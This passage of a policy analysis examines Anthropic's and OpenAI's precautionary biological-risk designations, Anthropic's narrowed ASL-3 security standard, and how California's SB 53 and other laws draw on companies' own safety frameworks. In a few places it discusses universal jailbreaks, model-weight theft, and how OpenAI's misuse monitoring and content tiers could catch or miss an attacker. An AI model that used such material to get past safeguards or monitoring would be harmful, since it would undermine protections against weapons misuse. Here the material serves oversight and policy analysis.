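Rivals matter too, because an attacker can switch to an equally capable model that has no protections. If that cuts *s* from 50% to 5%, the break-even chance rises tenfold, to 0.5%. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its protections in this situation if it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Each company has a reasonable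 case for such a clause, but if they all rely on one, they could all end up with weak protections.

### The change to Anthropic's security standard

The case for a precaution also depends on whether the protections are as strong as the company promised. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which defines whom the company must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights. The previous version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones. Anthropic counted insiders as sophisticated if they had access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. The standard still covered other employees.

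Critics accused Anthropic of weakening its security requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them. They pointed out that outsiders didn't know how many employees the exception covered. They also argued that hackers commonly break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't stop its own staff may not be able to stop organised criminals either. Some suspected, without proof, that Anthropic had broken its own policy before the change.

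Anthropic answers in the policy's changelog that the threat from novices involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It says such use is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, than from theft. It concludes that the relatively few employees who could steal the model make no significant difference to the risk. Anthropic (2026) calls the change a "minor revision" on its page of past versions.

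This answer is reasonable for biology, but incomplete. A single thief could give many people an unfiltered model by selling or publishing the weights, and might steal such a valuable model for reasons unrelated to weapons. The answer also doesn't explain the timing. If insiders never mattered much to this threat, Anthropic could have excluded them months earlier. It may have compared its actual security with the written standard just before the launch and found a gap, but outsiders can't check this.

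The remaining standard was still demanding. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. It also limited how fast data could leave its systems, which gives the company time to notice a theft because the weights are very large files. At 10 megabits per second, for example, a one-terabyte file would take about nine days to copy. Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

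Anthropic had also dropped a 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In March 2025 it gave up its commitment to define the tests for each level before developing models at the level below, saying this would add "unnecessary complexity". When Opus 4 came out, the policy defined the next capability threshold for weapons but left the matching protections to "a future update". Anthropic therefore ruled out the need for protections it had not yet specified. This omission mattered more in 2026, once the company's models came close to the higher threshold.

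### What OpenAI's framework guarantees

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines what the framework lets people do. It sorts the framework's provisions by strength. Those that demand or refuse an action are binding, while those that request, encourage, discourage or allow one are not.

Coggins and colleagues found that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains no binding requirements. The Safety Advisory Group is asked, but not required, to recommend safeguards for a model rated High. The chief executive (or a delegate) appoints the group's members, decides its resources, and can reject its advice or act without consulting it. The board may reverse a decision but doesn't have to. Coggins and colleagues also compared the framework with a catalogue of 24 kinds of AI risk and found that it prioritizes testing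 for only three.

The paper's claim that the framework guarantees nothing is correct, but it shows less than it might seem to. Part of the argument is that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", which is true of any company's voluntary policy, including Anthropic's. Many of the 21 neglected risks, such as biased outputs and environmental harm, have nothing to do with biological weapons, which are among the framework's priorities. The paper also uses a May 2024 announcement to support the claim that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-leads the board's safety committee, which was out of date because he had left the committee that September. And a company can do things it has not guaranteed, as OpenAI did when it added safeguards to ChatGPT agent.

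The analysis may soon be mainly of historical interest. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds that it had mostly set in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Three months earlier, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate document on how its practices fit new laws in California and Europe, but had kept the framework as their foundation.

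The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, published a much warmer assessment of OpenAI's actions. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran praises the company for classifying the agent as High without definitive evidence, and calls such precaution essential with emerging technologies. Teran also commends OpenAI for its detailed system card, use of outside testers and continuous monitoring, and wants other developers to follow its example.

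Teran points out that OpenAI had concluded that making a weapon would take weeks or months of repeated questions, so it could look for patterns of suspicious use and did not need to catch every dangerous question. It sorted biological content into red (blocked), yellow (only general answers) and green (usually allowed). If an attacker needed 20 suspicious conversations, and the monitoring had an independent 10% chance of catching each one, it would catch the attacker 88% of the time. In practice the chances are not independent, because someone who has got past a filter once can probably do it again.

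Teran relied on OpenAI's own description of the threat and the safeguards, and wrote that the real test would be how the safeguards performed. Teran did not settle how well they would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers given fuller access, or how quickly it would spot an attacker. SecureBio's later results on jailbreak resistance were mixed, since an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra relied almost entirely on OpenAI's monitoring in one hazardous test.

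### What would end a precaution

Critics can fairly object that if a company never says what would lead it to withdraw a precaution, nobody can test whether the precaution is still needed. If high scores suggest danger, middling scores leave the matter open, and no strong model scores low, the tests no longer affect the decision.

AI companies presented their precautionary biological-risk designations as responses to uncertainty, and such a response needs some account of what would end it. The protections can still be sensible without one, just as a city can reasonably keep a flood barrier without saying what would lead it to remove it.

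A usable condition would name a measurement, a result, a deadline and a consequence, all before anyone collected data. For example, a company might promise to run a laboratory trial within 18 months, using harmless tasks and a model without safeguards, and to act on the result as follows:

- If the 95% confidence interval for the rise in novices' success rate lies wholly below 10 percentage points, the company returns to ordinary protections.
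- If the interval lies wholly above 10 points, it keeps the protections and stops calling them precautionary.
- If the interval includes 10 points, it renews the designation for a fixed period and runs a larger trial.

If 10% of novices succeed without help and the model makes no difference, this trial needs about 190 people in each group to have a 90% chance of clearing the model. The total is two and a half times the number in the 2025 laboratory trial, which cost about $1.9 million. If costs rose in proportion, the new trial would cost nearly $5 million, a tenth of the annual cost of the protections in the earlier example.

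The condition must also specify how large an effect matters. In that example, the protections are justified only if the chance that the model is dangerous is at least 5%. Starting from a 10% chance, the 2025 trial should have lowered the estimate to about 3% if "dangerous" means tripling novices' odds of success, but only to 7% if it means doubling them. A company concerned only about a tripling could therefore have lifted its protections on mid-2025 models, while a company concerned about a doubling should have kept them.

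Neither company appears to have named a result that would oblige it to withdraw a biological designation. Anthropic wrote that it might lift the protections on Opus 4 but mentioned no test or date. The closest it came to a condition was in its 2025 policy, which listed the requirements for clearing any model. Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had identified the main threats, produce strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, show that researchers with an attacker's resources could not get useful help from it, and forecast how much it might improve before the next round of tests. In principle, Anthropic could have used this list to return Opus 4 to ASL-2, but the list contained no numbers, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the case was good enough. The policy also required them to re-approve the protections every year,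 but only to check that the protections were adequate, not whether the model still needed them.

In its 2026 policy, Anthropic plans to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections and gives no condition for lifting them. In October 2024, it had stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, because its most accurate tests changed often and older ones might miss new risks or be too strict. Those reasons are a good argument against committing to a benchmark score years ahead, but not against committing to a review date and a standard of evidence.

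OpenAI has numerical indicative thresholds, but a score below them does not require the Safety Advisory Group to conclude that a model is not High. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework does not discuss the details of the tests. OpenAI has also said that laboratory studies might change its conclusion about GPT-6 Astra, but this remark does not commit it to act on any particular result.

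OpenAI showed with GPT-6 Astra that a company can replace a precautionary cybersecurity designation with one based on a finding. The biology designations have no set condition for ending them. This probably does little harm to public safety, because the protections stay in place in the meantime. But without a deadline or a target, neither company has much reason to pay for the trial that could settle the question.

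## Grounds for legislation: how lawmakers and officials have read the designations

In September 2025, California's legislature passed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks. The people who wrote and promoted the bill quoted Anthropic and OpenAI as evidence that the risks were growing. In 2026, members of Congress also cited the companies when discussing AI and biological weapons. Officials often relied on a related statement, such as a forecast or a joint letter, instead of the designation. Some officials included the companies' caveats, and others left them out.

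### The governor's demand for evidence

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, partly over concerns about evidence. The bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wrote that any California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reprinted his veto message in its July analysis of SB 53.

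Newsom then asked three academic and policy leaders to form a working group, which published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that evidence includes simulations, adversarial tests, comparisons with past technologies, and research by the companies closest to the technology, as well as harm that has already happened. They pointed out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm.

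Bommasani and colleagues are right that a government can act on a prediction, since otherwise it would have to wait for an attack. But their nuclear example makes the biological case look easier than it is. Physicists can predict a nuclear explosion from a well-tested theory, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of how much a chatbot helps a novice in a laboratory. Bommasani's group acknowledges elsewhere that the science is weak, calling current methods of testing AI models "nascent and ad hoc".

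Bommasani and colleagues also drew lessons from the tobacco industry, which suppressed research on the harm its products did, though they added that they were not accusing AI companies of similar motives. A company that makes a precautionary designation does nearly the opposite of what tobacco companies did, because it publicises a danger that it has not established. The remedy they propose, "trust but verify", suits both situations, since an outside check would catch a company that exaggerated a risk as well as one that hid it.

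### What the California report took from the companies

In section 1.4, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that since the veto, and even since their March draft, more evidence had emerged that AI models add to the risk of novices using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They relied mainly on the companies' own reports, which they said showed "concerning capability jumps across threat categories".

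| Company statement they cited | What kind of evidence it is |
|---|---|
| OpenAI rated its models' risk "Medium" in February 2025 | A rating below High |
| Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" in February that its next model might need ASL-3 | A forecast |
| OpenAI wrote in April that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices | A forecast |
| Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May | A precautionary designation |
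| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an early-warning alert | An alert about cyberattacks, not weapons |

Only the Opus 4 entry is a designation. OpenAI did not treat a model as High until a month after the California report. It had also repeated its "on the cusp" sentence from an earlier system card, so most of the new evidence on biology since March came from Opus 4 and from the high score of OpenAI's o3 on a virology test.

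Bommasani and colleagues kept the caveat about Opus 4 but garbled it, writing that Anthropic "could not rule out that these safeguards were not needed". Read literally, this means the safeguards might have been unnecessary, whereas Anthropic meant that they might have been necessary. Most readers will probably work out the intended meaning, and the sentence does at least convey that Anthropic was unsure.

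More seriously, Section 1.4 omits the comparison with ordinary resources. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what people already face from older technologies such as search engines. Anthropic's planning trial had measured almost exactly this, though only for written plans, but Section 1.4 does not mention it. The section reports that Opus 4 helped users find sensitive biological knowledge and sources of nuclear-grade uranium, without saying how much a search engine would have helped them.

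Bommasani and colleagues drew modest conclusions. They listed biological attacks among the risks with "unclear but growing evidence", called the evidence inconclusive, and took no position on any bill. They recommended policies that would produce more evidence, such as company disclosure, outside testing and incident reporting. A precautionary designation is a good argument for such policies, because if the company with the best access to a model cannot tell whether it is dangerous, the public has a reason to want better information.

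The second *International AI Safety Report*, from 2026, states the caveat more clearly. Bengio and colleagues wrote that several companies had added safeguards after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, and did not claim that the models gave such help. Their summary applies Anthropic's wording, "could not rule out", to several companies, although OpenAI had said that it lacked definitive evidence. It also makes the tests sound more decisive than they were for Opus 4, since Anthropic had planned to add safeguards to that model regardless of the results. A lawmaker who repeated the summary would still give colleagues a fair account of the designations.

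### How SB 53 used OpenAI's forecast

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told an Assembly committee that SB 53 incorporated aspects of the working group's report, according to a CalMatters transcript. At its hearing on 16 July 2025, the committee had proposed requiring developers to publish their capability thresholds, in addition to the descriptions of tests and safeguards that the bill already required.

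To support this, the committee quoted Google's cyberattack alert and OpenAI's "on the cusp" passage, including the caveat that the models had not yet crossed the threshold. It drew a limited conclusion, which holds even if no current model is dangerous. Because companies were already using thresholds to decide when a model needed more protection, the state should make them publish the thresholds so that outside experts could test the models against them.

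Wiener agreed to the change, and a simpler version of it was still in the bill in September. This is the clearest case of a company's statement about biological risk contributing to the bill's text. The statement was a forecast by OpenAI, not a designation by either company.

Another July amendment would have given designations a direct legal role by requiring a developer to tell the state's Attorney General the first time one of its models attained a threshold the developer had set for itself. OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent as High the day after the hearing. Under such a rule, it would have had to decide whether a model it treated as High only as a precaution had "attained" the threshold. Legislators removed this duty before the final vote.

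The committee was less careful elsewhere in the same analysis. It wrote that chatbots could help untrained people make biological weapons "at least in theory", and cited the 2023 classroom exercise at MIT. A few pages later it made its strongest claim about biology, stating without a source that a frontier model can guide a user in making a deadly new pathogen. Neither company had claimed this. Help with such new threats falls under their higher thresholds, which neither said its models had reached.

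### How "unclear" disappeared

Bommasani and colleagues used the phrase "unclear but growing evidence" for a group of risks that included AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. People on the same side of the SB 53 debate later repeated the phrase differently.

| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| California report, June 2025 | "unclear but growing evidence" |
| Letter from the bill's supporters, July | "unclear but growing evidence" |
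| Wiener's statement to the committee, July | "growing evidence" |
| Proposed finding in the bill, July | "growing evidence" that AI "could pose catastrophic risks" |

Wiener attributed the shortened version to the working group, and another analysis by the California Legislature reprinted his statement. The advocacy groups lobbying for the bill quoted the full phrase, so a supporter could evidently make the case without dropping the caveat. The proposed finding uses the word "could", which makes it somewhat more careful than Wiener's statement. But "growing evidence" on its own suggests that the evidence clearly points one way and is getting stronger, while "unclear but growing" leaves open what it will show.

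The week after the bill passed, Senator Scott Wiener's office issued a press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, that named the companies but left out their caveats. It quotes the California report on the growing evidence about weapons and on the "concerning capability jumps" in companies' own reporting. The office inserted the words "including OpenAI and Anthropic" into the quotation, which is accurate because both companies are among the examples in the original. However, the quotation ends before the sentence about what Anthropic could not rule out, so a reader would learn that both companies had reported something alarming but not that neither had established the danger.

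### What influence the designations had on state laws

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) cited no company designations in its September analysis of SB 53, although there were more to cite than in July. By 11 September 2025, when the committee considered the bill again, Anthropic had designated Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and OpenAI had designated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. The committee also left out OpenAI's "on the cusp" passage and still relied on the MIT exercise in discussing biological weapons.

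Legislators had meanwhile weakened the bill to meet opponents' concerns, dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. These changes give no sign that the designations of July and August alarmed legislators.

The documented link between Anthropic's designation and the law is weak. Bommasani and colleagues cited the designation, and Wiener based parts of SB 53 on their work. But the working group had published its draft two months before Anthropic released Opus 4, so the designation cannot have prompted the project. At most, it strengthened a case the group was already making. Nothing in these documents shows that either company's designation changed a legislator's vote or a clause of the bill.

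OpenAI's designation also came too late to affect the New York legislature's vote on its AI safety bill, the RAISE Act. The legislature had already passed the bill by the time of the California hearing on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its designation on 17 July. Bommasani and colleagues mention that policymakers in New York and Illinois were considering bills with similar aims, which suggests that interest in such laws did not depend on that summer's events.

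### Opponents who called the risks hypothetical

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed SB 53 for reasons that also apply to precautionary designations. It told the committee that the bill covered "hypothetical scenarios" and would make developers prepare for speculative misuse instead of "actual, demonstrable harms". It worried that officials might investigate a company over "what a model might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done".

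A precautionary designation concerns what a model might enable, so it would count for very little under this standard. The objection has some force, because a law that punishes companies for vague possibilities gives them no clear way to comply, and the companies' own thresholds are vague too. But for biological weapons, requiring demonstrated harm comes close to ruling out any action, because nobody can safely demonstrate the harm in a test and a demonstration outside a test would be an attack.

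The Chamber of Progress also complained that the bill identified dangerous models by how much they cost to train. It preferred a rule based on what models can do and how people use them. Anthropic and OpenAI attempt roughly this with their capability thresholds, so the companies and the bill's opponents had similar positions on this point.

The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it, but they acknowledged "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models." They objected that the bill would miss such models because it covered only large developers. They also wanted it to follow the marginal-risk standard in the California report, which the bill's supporters used too.

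The September version partly met that standard. It excluded risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. Requiring a non-AI source stops a company from defending its product on the grounds that a rival's chatbot provides the same information. The fixed years that Anthropic and OpenAI use for comparison have the same effect.

Other officials have questioned the companies' motives instead of their evidence. David Sacks, for example, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, though not over its biological tests. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stricter federal rules in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that the company was protecting its dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing.

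### Does voluntary caution make a law unnecessary?

A sceptic can accept that the designations were sincere and still oppose a law. Anthropic and OpenAI added stronger protections in 2025 although no statute required it. On this view, the voluntary system was already working, and a law would add paperwork and might lock in today's methods while the science is still changing.

Supporters of SB 53 also cited the companies' own precautions. The bill's proposed findings noted that developers had already volunteered to write safety protocols and release risk assessments. Its sponsors took this as evidence that developers could easily comply, calling the new duties minimal compared with what the companies were already doing.

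Anthropic supported the bill. In a letter to the committee, the company wrote that the bill would formalise what it and other leading developers already did, but that without a law companies "could face growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". This worry is reasonable, given that both companies' frameworks contain clauses about less careful rivals.

In the version of the letter that the committee printed, Anthropic mentioned its Responsible Scaling Policy and its system cards but not ASL-3 or Claude Opus 4. If Anthropic had made the ASL-3 designation to frighten legislators, it would presumably have reminded them of it. The omission is only weak evidence against that motive, because the committee could read about Opus 4 elsewhere.

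The case against relying on voluntary caution is strongest for companies that have shown less of it. The designations show that two developers would act as a precaution, but not whether a developer with no capability thresholds would do the same. A legislator who is reassured by them is generalising from the companies that chose to make them. This argument supports a law that holds every developer to some minimum, but it does not show how strict that minimum should be.

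Some campaigners thought California's standard was too low. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, opposed using the state's law as a national model. It quoted the California report's remark that "transparency alone is insufficient". Its references include TIME's article about Opus 4 and an article in The Hill about OpenAI's safeguards. Relying on press coverage is risky here because TIME did not mention that every participant's plan had critical failures.

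### The June 2026 letter to Congress

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter to Congress warning about biological weapons, according to Quartz (2026). Two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, organised the letter. It had 69 signatories, according to NSCEB (2026), the federal commission on emerging biotechnology.

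Tech leaders asked Congress to regulate companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA rather than AI models. They wanted these companies to be required to screen orders and keep records, so that a person who had learned how to make a pathogen would find it harder to buy the parts. Williams (2026) explains in *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make* that such screening was largely voluntary and that a bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would require it.

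The signatories warned of "a real possibility" that the lack of knowledge that has held back would-be attackers will "meaningfully erode". This hedged prediction fits what the companies had written in their system cards. The headlines, however, were in the present tense. Fortune ran Quiroz-Gutierrez's (2026) report on the letter, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, under a headline stating that AI "is making it too easy" to design and create bioweapons.

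On 24 June, Senator Jon Ossoff wrote to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, and kept the signatories' hedge by quoting their sentence about a "real possibility". Ossoff (2026) was less precise in his own words, writing that AI "is now capable of developing synthetic nucleic acid". A model can design a genetic sequence, but somebody still has to manufacture it, which is the reason for screening orders. His claim is also about AI as a design tool, whereas the 2025 designations were about chatbots helping novices.

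The AI executives were asking Congress to regulate an industry other than their own, and companies that sell DNA would pay for the screening. But executives from gene synthesis companies signed too, so the proposal had support from people whose businesses would have to carry it out.

Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology* and is a critic of drastic AI policy, also signed *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), according to a bookmark from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. People who disagree about how dangerous AI models are can agree on screening, because it would also stop an attacker who had learned everything from textbooks. Congress could require screening without deciding whether Anthropic and OpenAI were right about their models.

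The letter may help the screening bill, but it did not start the effort. NSCEB described the letter as support for legislation already taking shape, and Williams wrote that lawmakers had made some progress.

A few days later, Anthropic went much further and proposed mandatory independent testing of the most powerful models, with the government able to block or delay a release that posed a catastrophic risk. According to Quartz (2026), the rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by developers that earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. The tests would cover four risks, including biological weapons. This proposal does depend on how dangerous the models are, and officials would need better evidence than a precautionary designation to decide which releases to block.

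### Greg Casar and the misuse cases

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that scientists had used Claude for research with possible weapons applications. Representative Greg Casar responded by rejecting reliance on voluntary caution, saying that the country was "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction", according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Report Says Company Blocked Possible Use of AI Model* (2026). Casar was already campaigning for a ban on "superintelligent" AI.

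The remark omits Anthropic's main caveat, that the scientists may not have intended any harm. But Casar's complaint about who is in charge does not depend on it. Anthropic chose which users to investigate, which accounts to ban and what to tell the public, and it would have made the same choices if the research had been part of a weapons programme. The cases are therefore a better argument for outside oversight than for a ban, since they provide little evidence about how dangerous the models are.

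Casar's distrust of Anthropic extended beyond biology. In a letter about the company's security incidents, he asked whether it would commit to safeguards that guaranteed no such incident would happen again, and complained that it had not addressed this in its previous reply.

Others drew a milder conclusion from the same disclosure. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report growing calls for the government to review new models instead of relying on voluntary consultations, as it does now. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told them the public needs to know that somebody is checking the most powerful models for national security risks.

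They also cite a survey of more than 100 national security experts, in which 70% thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will do so within two or three years. Because this figure combines experts who think AI already increases the risk with those who expect it to later, it doesn't show how many believe that current models have crossed the novice threshold.

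### The evidence in public comments

Members of Congress and state legislators can cite any evidence they like, but a federal agency that proposes a rule generally has to invite public comments and consider them. Critics of the industry fear that AI companies could use this procedure to overwhelm officials with technical material that only the companies can produce or interpret, a problem known as information capture.

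Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from 10 federal agencies. They removed very short comments, mass campaigns and files they could not analyse, which left 2,664 comments. They then used AI models to extract and classify the sources each commenter cited.

After adjusting for comment length, Tran and colleagues found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The research was split almost evenly between peer-reviewed articles and preprints, which have not yet been peer reviewed. Every type of commenter cited its own work, but a small group of organisations accounted for more than half of all self-citations.

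Tran and colleagues conclude that companies probably do not capture regulators through comments alone. This is some reassurance for anyone who fears that officials hear only the companies' side, but the method could miss evidence about designations. Tran and colleagues counted citations, so a company that described its own tests without citing a source would appear to offer no evidence. They also excluded reports attached to comments, and a company could easily submit a system card that way. None of their main categories (research articles, legal citations, government resources and websites) separates out companies' safety documents. The study therefore shows who supplies evidence on AI in general, but not how often anyone cited ASL-3 or OpenAI's High category.

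Legislators' sources may be more partisan than those in the comments. Tran and colleagues cite earlier work by Furnas and others, which found that congressional committees and think tanks aligned with different parties relied on largely different research. Only 5% of the papers they cited were cited by both sides.

Even a citation by an official would not prove that a designation had made a difference. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules in which a researcher named Love found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Agencies often cite comments they reject so that they can show a court they considered them. To show that a designation influenced a rule, a researcher would need to find a change in the text and evidence that officials made it because of the designation.

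## What changes when law attaches duties to a company's own designation

When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a precautionary designation in May 2025, no American AI law required it to keep the protections it had promised. Since 1 January 2026, California has been able to seek a fine from a large developer that doesn't follow its own safety framework. A voluntary precaution can therefore create a legal duty even when no official has decided whether the model is dangerous.

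### How a designation becomes binding

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for its most powerful models. A designation then gains legal effect in four steps:

1. The developer publishes its capability thresholds and the protections that go with them.
2. It tests a new model and decides whether to designate it.
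3. If it designates the model, its framework calls for stricter protections.
4. SB 53 requires it to comply with the framework, so the state's Attorney General can sue if the protections are missing.

California's statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One way a model can pose such a risk is by giving "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon. But the developer chooses the tests for this ability and decides which scores show that a model has it.

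SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer that designates a model below that threshold probably takes on no duty under this law, however good the model is at biology. A developer can also rewrite its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

### What the other laws add

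New York and Illinois have copied much of this approach. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The Illinois law takes effect the same day, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

| Law | Who judges whether a model meets a threshold | What the developer discloses | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
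|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer | Framework; summary of each model's risk assessment | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer | Framework; serious incidents | None required | $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Much as in California, plus a redacted audit report | Yearly from 2028 | Civil penalties, with a separate limit for repeat violations |
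| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer, but regulators can run their own tests | Framework and model report, mainly to regulators | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In Illinois, a developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It must also send copies of the audit report to the Attorney General and the state's emergency agency (Hoodline, *Illinois puts big AI on the hot seat*, 2026). An auditor can easily check whether a designated model has the filters that the framework promises. It is harder to audit a decision *not* to designate. If the framework leaves that decision to an internal group, the auditor can confirm that the group met and saw the results, but may have no standard for calling its judgement wrong.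 A yearly audit is also slow for an industry in which OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within about five months.

European regulators have more power. A developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the Code of Practice, which lets it set its own risk tiers but requires them to be measurable. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their sale, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The Commission doesn't have to accept a company's view that a model is below a threshold.

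The White House accord that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 is voluntary. *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) says the accord calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and board oversight, but largely leaves companies to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

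### One model, two decisions

Suppose a developer covered by SB 53 uses Anthropic's 2025 thresholds for a virology task, where a score below 50% rules out the capability of concern and a score above 80% rules it in. Its new model scores 65%, which is inconclusive, and its other test results are too. The table compares the legal duties the developer would have with and without a precautionary designation, assuming its framework allows either choice.

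| | It designates the model | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Publishes a summary | Publishes a summary |
| Stricter protections | Must apply them | May release the model without them |
| Missing protections | Up to $1 million per violation | No violation |
| Public statements | Must not mislead people about the risk or its safeguards | The same |
| Illinois audit | Covers the decision and the protections | Covers the decision |

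The developer has to disclose about as much either way. The main difference is that a designation turns the protections into a legal obligation.

Some frameworks don't allow this choice. Under Anthropic's 2025 rule for models it could not clear, releasing the 65% model with ordinary protections would violate the framework, and therefore SB 53. But under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group could weigh the same evidence and decide that the model was not High, and the law would require nothing more. The law could therefore require different protections for identical models because the two companies wrote different rules for handling uncertainty.

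The law also can't make a framework stricter than its text. Coggins and colleagues found that OpenAI's framework contains no binding requirements. If they are right, a chief executive who rejects the Safety Advisory Group's advice is arguably still complying with the framework.

### The incentive to designate less

A company that designates a model now risks penalties if its protections turn out to have gaps. It can reduce that risk by designating fewer models. The strength of this incentive depends on the size of the penalty.

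In the earlier invented example, protections with a net cost of $40 million were worth adding if the chance of a $10 billion loss was above 0.4%. If the company also expected to pay one $1 million fine for designating, that threshold would rise only to 0.41%. A European fine could raise it much more, because a fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in turnover. If the company could avoid the risk of that fine by not designating, a 10% chance of paying it would add $60 million to the expected cost of designating and raise the threshold to 1%.

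The law also gives companies some reason not to clear a model on weak evidence. A company that does so may have to defend the decision after an attack, and SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

The incentive is probably weak at the novice threshold, where Anthropic and OpenAI already have the protections in place, and much stronger at the next level. OpenAI's framework calls for halting development when a model is Critical, which could cost far more than any fine in the state laws.

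A company can also avoid duties by writing vaguer thresholds. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they define and assess their thresholds, but not to make them precise. Anthropic's 2026 rewording of CB-2 made that threshold harder to reach, though this doesn't show that the law was the reason. Anthropic had also narrowed its security standard in May 2025, before SB 53 was finalized.

A developer could also respond by testing less. It must summarise the assessments it carries out under its framework, so if it promises few tests, it has little to report. A rule like Anthropic's 2025 policy removes this advantage, because a developer that skips the tests can't show that the model doesn't need the protections and has to apply them. But a developer might then designate every new model and stop investigating, which would protect the public without telling it any more about the risks.

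Outside auditors could counter these incentives if they saw the full results, including abandoned tests, and could report that a decision was unreasonable. It would also help if the company did not choose its own auditor, since an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Government testers do not depend on the company for contracts, and they may have access to classified knowledge about weapons. They could run their own tests on a version of the model without safeguards, so a company could not avoid an unwelcome result by not testing for it.

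### The complaints about OpenAI

The first public accusation under SB 53 concerned cybersecurity. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High in that category. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) uses almost the same language as OpenAI's biology designations. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold, but could not rule it out.

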